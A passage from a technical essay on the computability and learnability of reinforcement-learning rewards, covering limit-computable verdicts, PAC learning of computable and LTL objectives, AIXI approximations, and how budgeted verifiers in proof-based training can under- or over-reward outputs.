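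A cleverer method would fail too. Suppose a program G produces a guess for every program and every budget, and its guesses about each program are eventually right. A standard construction lets us write a program D that has access to its own text. On input n, D runs G on itself with budgets n, n + 1, n + 2, ... and stops at the first guess of "doesn't always halt".

If the guesses settle on "always halts", D never stops on a large enough input, so the guesses are wrong. If they settle on "doesn't always halt", D finds such a guess on every input and always stops, so they are wrong again. G therefore cannot exist, and the question is not limit-computable.

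A reward for termination proofs avoids this difficulty. Whether a program has a termination proof is semi-decidable, and whether a submitted proof is valid is decidable. However, some programs that always halt have no such proof.

### Learning with a finite number of samples

Even when software can compute a reward, a learner may be unable to find a good policy, because it isn't told how the environment responds to its actions. Learning theory uses a guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must find a policy within ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses must be calculable from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

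*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every computable objective has this guarantee. An objective assigns a score to an infinite sequence of states and actions. It is computable if a program can read the sequence from the beginning and calculate the score to any requested precision. The theorem assumes that the score is bounded, that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the learner can return to the starting state at any time.

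The proof works as follows:

1. To reach a given precision, the program must stop after reading finitely many steps of the sequence.
2. Because each step has only finitely many possibilities, a single number of steps H is enough for all sequences, and a program can compute H.
3. The learner can therefore replace the objective with one that gives a single reward at step H and ignores everything later.
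4. An existing algorithm learns such finite tasks with a PAC guarantee.

For example, if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the total.

A related theorem in the same paper covers uniformly continuous objectives, where for any precision, some fixed number of initial steps determines the score to within that precision. The theorem counts only samples, not computation, and assumes that the learner can look up the exact score of any infinite sequence. Neither condition is necessary for learning. For example, suppose an objective gives 0 to the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep growing, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, because a sequence can match this one for any number of steps and then differ. But in an environment with finitely many states, a policy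 without memory has zero probability of producing the exact sequence, so every such policy is optimal and learning is trivial.

### Goals without a deadline

The objective "eventually reach the goal" is not continuous either. A path that first reaches the goal at step 1,000,001 and one that never reaches it can be identical for the first million steps, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm can learn such objectives with a PAC guarantee in every environment.

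The argument uses two environments that look alike. In both, an agent is in a room with two buttons. In the first, each press of the left button takes the agent to the goal with probability p, and each press of the right button takes it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The best policy in each is to keep pressing the button that can lead to the goal, which eventually gets the agent there with probability 1.

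Until a press has some effect, the agent has no information about which button is correct. After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and the agent can then do no better than guess. To keep the probability of a wrong choice below δ in both environments, it needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. For a failure probability of 10%, that is 161 presses if p is 1%, 1,609 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can never be sure that it has pressed often enough.

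A deadline removes the problem. Suppose the agent must reach the goal within 100 presses. If p is as small as one in a million, the correct button is hard to find, but even the best policy succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong button barely reduces the probability of success.

The full theorem covers goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), such as "always stay upright" or "eventually reach the goal". An LTL goal is learnable with a PAC guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. As with verdicts, these goals fall into classes. "Stay upright for two steps" is like a decidable question, "eventually reach the goal" is like a semi-decidable one, and "never reach the dead end" is like a co-semi-decidable one. Yang and colleagues also tested algorithms from three earlier papers. In the two-button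 environment, the number of samples these algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem requires one algorithm to work in every finite environment without knowing the transition probabilities. A guarantee is possible if the algorithm knows a minimum for those probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that instead uses a measure of how quickly a policy approaches its goal. Another option is to give the goal a random deadline, which makes the objective computable. If each step has a 1% chance of being the last, the probability that the deadline passes within 459 steps is more than 99%.

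Without such help, a learner can still find optimal policies in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this for all LTL goals in finite environments. The method turns each goal into a long-run average reward, which requires some memory. For example, suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit doesn't affect a long-run average, so a reward without memory can't distinguish one visit from none. If a small automaton counts the visits, the reward can be 1 at each step after the first visit and 0 after a second. The learner's policy eventually becomes optimal, but as with a limit-computable value, the learner cannot detect when this has happened.

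Theorem proving differs from the two-button example because Lean is deterministic and its rules are public, but the policy still has to learn which texts are proofs. The arithmetic is similar, since there is no way to determine how many failures justify giving up when the prover's success rate is unknown. Limiting the output length makes "produce a valid proof" a finite task, so the positive theorem applies. But the proof of that theorem treats every possible history as a separate state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ histories, so the guarantee has no practical value.

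### Near-optimal agents and AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of ideal reinforcement learning. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI. If one could, another program could predict each of AIXI's actions and give it a reward of 0 until it deviated from the prediction and 1 at every step afterwards. AIXI gives this environment some weight, so it would eventually deviate as its expected reward from behaving predictably shrank towards 0, which contradicts the prediction.

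Leike and Hutter asked whether a program could approximate AIXI in the limit. Two features of AIXI's original definition make this difficult. First, two actions can have equal values, and a program can estimate those values ever more closely without ever confirming that they are equal, just as it can't confirm that the discounted proof reward above is exactly 0. Second, the definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops responding. Deciding whether a program produces output at every step is like deciding whether it halts on every input, so it is not limit-computable.

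Both problems can be fixed. An agent doesn't have to detect ties if it accepts any action within ε of the best, and a revised definition of value also counts rewards received before an environment stops. With these two changes, Leike and Hutter proved that a limit-computable agent exists for every ε above 0, assuming rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, and discount weights that are lower semicomputable and have a finite sum.

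One of their proofs contains a choice much like a prover's. The agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2, or a gamble that gives a reward of 1 if a search succeeds. If the agent gambles and the search never succeeds, the environment never responds again. Suppose the search is for a proof of some statement. If the agent gives this environment enough weight, any policy within 1/9 of the best must gamble exactly when the statement is provable, so no program can compute such a policy. A limit-computable agent can revise its choice as the search continues, but a real agent has to act at some point.

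These difficulties come largely from considering every possible environment. If the agent knows the environment and the environment is certain to continue, a near-optimal policy is computable, provided that the discount weights are too. Even then, the value of a policy can be uncomputable without discounting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a simple environment with a hidden bit that the agent can reveal at any time. For any program e, there is a policy that runs e for t steps at time t and reveals the bit once e has halted. If a late reveal is worth as much as an early one, the value of this policy depends on whether e ever halts, so no program can evaluate every such policy. If a reveal loses 1% of its value per step, running e for 458 steps is enough to compute the policy's value to within 0.01.

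*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to goals that depend on the whole history instead of a sum of rewards. An optimal policy may not exist if the goal is discontinuous. For instance, suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is 1 − 1/t at time t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

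For continuous goals, they proved that the expected value of a policy is lower semicomputable if the score is never negative and both the score and the probabilities of the histories are lower semicomputable. When an environment may stop responding, the calculation assumes the worst possible continuation. With ordinary rewards that can be 0, this means no further reward, much as training software gives 0 to a rollout whose check never finishes. In both cases, more computation can only raise the estimate. If rewards can be negative and the agent keeps the reward it had collected when the environment stopped, the value is generally not lower semicomputable. The theorem doesn't cover a score of 1 for producing a valid proof at any time, because that goal is discontinuous, but it does cover the discounted version.

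Wyeth and colleagues consider agents whose environment contains other learning agents. A problem composer and a prover that learn together during training are such agents. For every game that a program can simulate, they construct limit-computable strategies that converge to a near-equilibrium, even if the players don't know the game at first. In a near-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The result is about idealised Bayesian players and does not directly apply to GRPO, which has no comparable guarantee.

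### Do these classes matter in training?

Training software checks an output for a limited time and records a number, so the reward it uses is always computable. One could conclude that the computability classes are irrelevant.

Two other facts support this view. First, a training set is finite. For any 10,000 statements, there is a table of the 10,000 correct answers, so provability on that set is trivially decidable, even if nobody knows what the table contains. Second, decidable questions can be just as infeasible to answer in practice. Whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 characters is decidable, but with an alphabet of 100 characters there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to check.

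On this view, the amount of computation required matters more than computability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares tasks with checkable answers to problems in the complexity class NP, whose solutions are fast to check but may be slow to find. According to the paper, verifiable-reward training exploits this structure, and the verifier's reward for such tasks contains no noise from subjective disagreement.

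The class of the intended reward determines how a budgeted reward can differ from it. If the intended reward is 1 for a provable statement, a budgeted search can only err by giving too little reward. A large enough budget corrects this error for any particular provable statement, but no computable budget corrects it for all of them. If the intended reward is 1 for a program without failing inputs, a finite set of correct tests can only err by giving too much reward, and adding more tests eventually catches any particular faulty program. If the intended reward is 1 for a program that halts on every input, a budgeted reward can err in either direction, and no way of increasing the budget makes it eventually right about every program.

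The experiments with faulty verifiers suggest that rewarding wrong outputs can do more harm than failing to reward correct ones. A test suite can reward an incorrect program. If a proof of correctness is required instead, some correct programs get no reward, but no program that violates its specification is rewarded as long as the checker is sound. Kim argues that the classes are useful because they show which restrictions make a problem easier, such as requiring a program to be correct only on a finite range of data.

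*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further and argues that any fixed formal verifier must fail to certify some outputs that comply with a policy, meaning a set of rules. This can't be true of rules that a program can check directly, because even modest axioms can prove the result of any finite computation. For example, every sorted list has a proof that it is sorted. The limit applies to properties such as "this program never violates its specification", which a finite check can't always establish.

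It is not known how much of the gap in real training comes from undecidability. When the EPFL researchers gave 870 timed-out proofs ten times as long, 797 received a verdict, so most of that gap came from the time limit. This is expected, because proof checking is decidable apart from the kernel's rare exceptions. There is no comparable measurement for unproved statements. A longer search may find proofs for some of them, but it can't show how many of the rest would stay unproved however long the search ran.
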